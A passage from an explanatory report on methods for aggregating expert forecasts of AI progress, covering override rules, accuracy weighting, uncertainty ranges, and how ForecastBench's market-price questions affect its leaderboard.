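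If the index must have a single figure, its makers can state in advance when experts may override a score. A rule might let reviewers discount a result only for a listed fault, such as a chance that the system had seen the answers, and only until a test without that fault is available. Under this rule, reviewers could have rejected the backtests early in the year but would have had to accept the live results in the summer. They could not have discounted a result just because they found it implausible that a language model could forecast. Such a rule seems the most useful safeguard against outdated opinions, but it is untested, and none of the indices described so far appears to have one.

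Weighting experts by their past accuracy is the most tested approach, though mainly outside AI. It beat equal weighting in most of the studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes holding regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panel's most accurate members and see what else they believe.

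The 2022 tournament shows the limits of this approach. An equal mix of its two groups would have given the four AI results an average probability of about 17%. Putting all the weight on the domain experts, the better group, would have raised that only to about 25%. Giving more weight to the better forecasters can't correct a mistake that nearly the whole panel shares. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good record on next year's benchmarks may not show whose opinion to trust about the longer term.

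A range around expert forecasts should cover both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, these two sources each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. If variation means variance, a range based only on the spread of best guesses would be about 30% too narrow. Wider ranges would also have made experts less surprised by results on the MATH benchmark.

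The OECD recalculated its 2021 ratings under three ways of counting uncertain answers and votes. The literacy rating ranged from 80% to 83% and the numeracy rating from 66% to 73%. The numeracy range looks small, but counting only the six returning experts had turned an apparent decline into an increase. Changing the formula can't reveal how much a result depends on which experts are counted, so the makers of an index should also recalculate it with some of the experts left out.

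Recalculating the ForecastBench leaderboard without its prediction-market questions would show how far the finding of equality depends on them. The overall score gives equal weight to these questions, which come from markets where people bet on events, and to questions based on statistical data. For the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A system that only copied the price would therefore do very well on half of the test. But the superforecasters' median didn't beat the price either, so this half can't show that people are still ahead.
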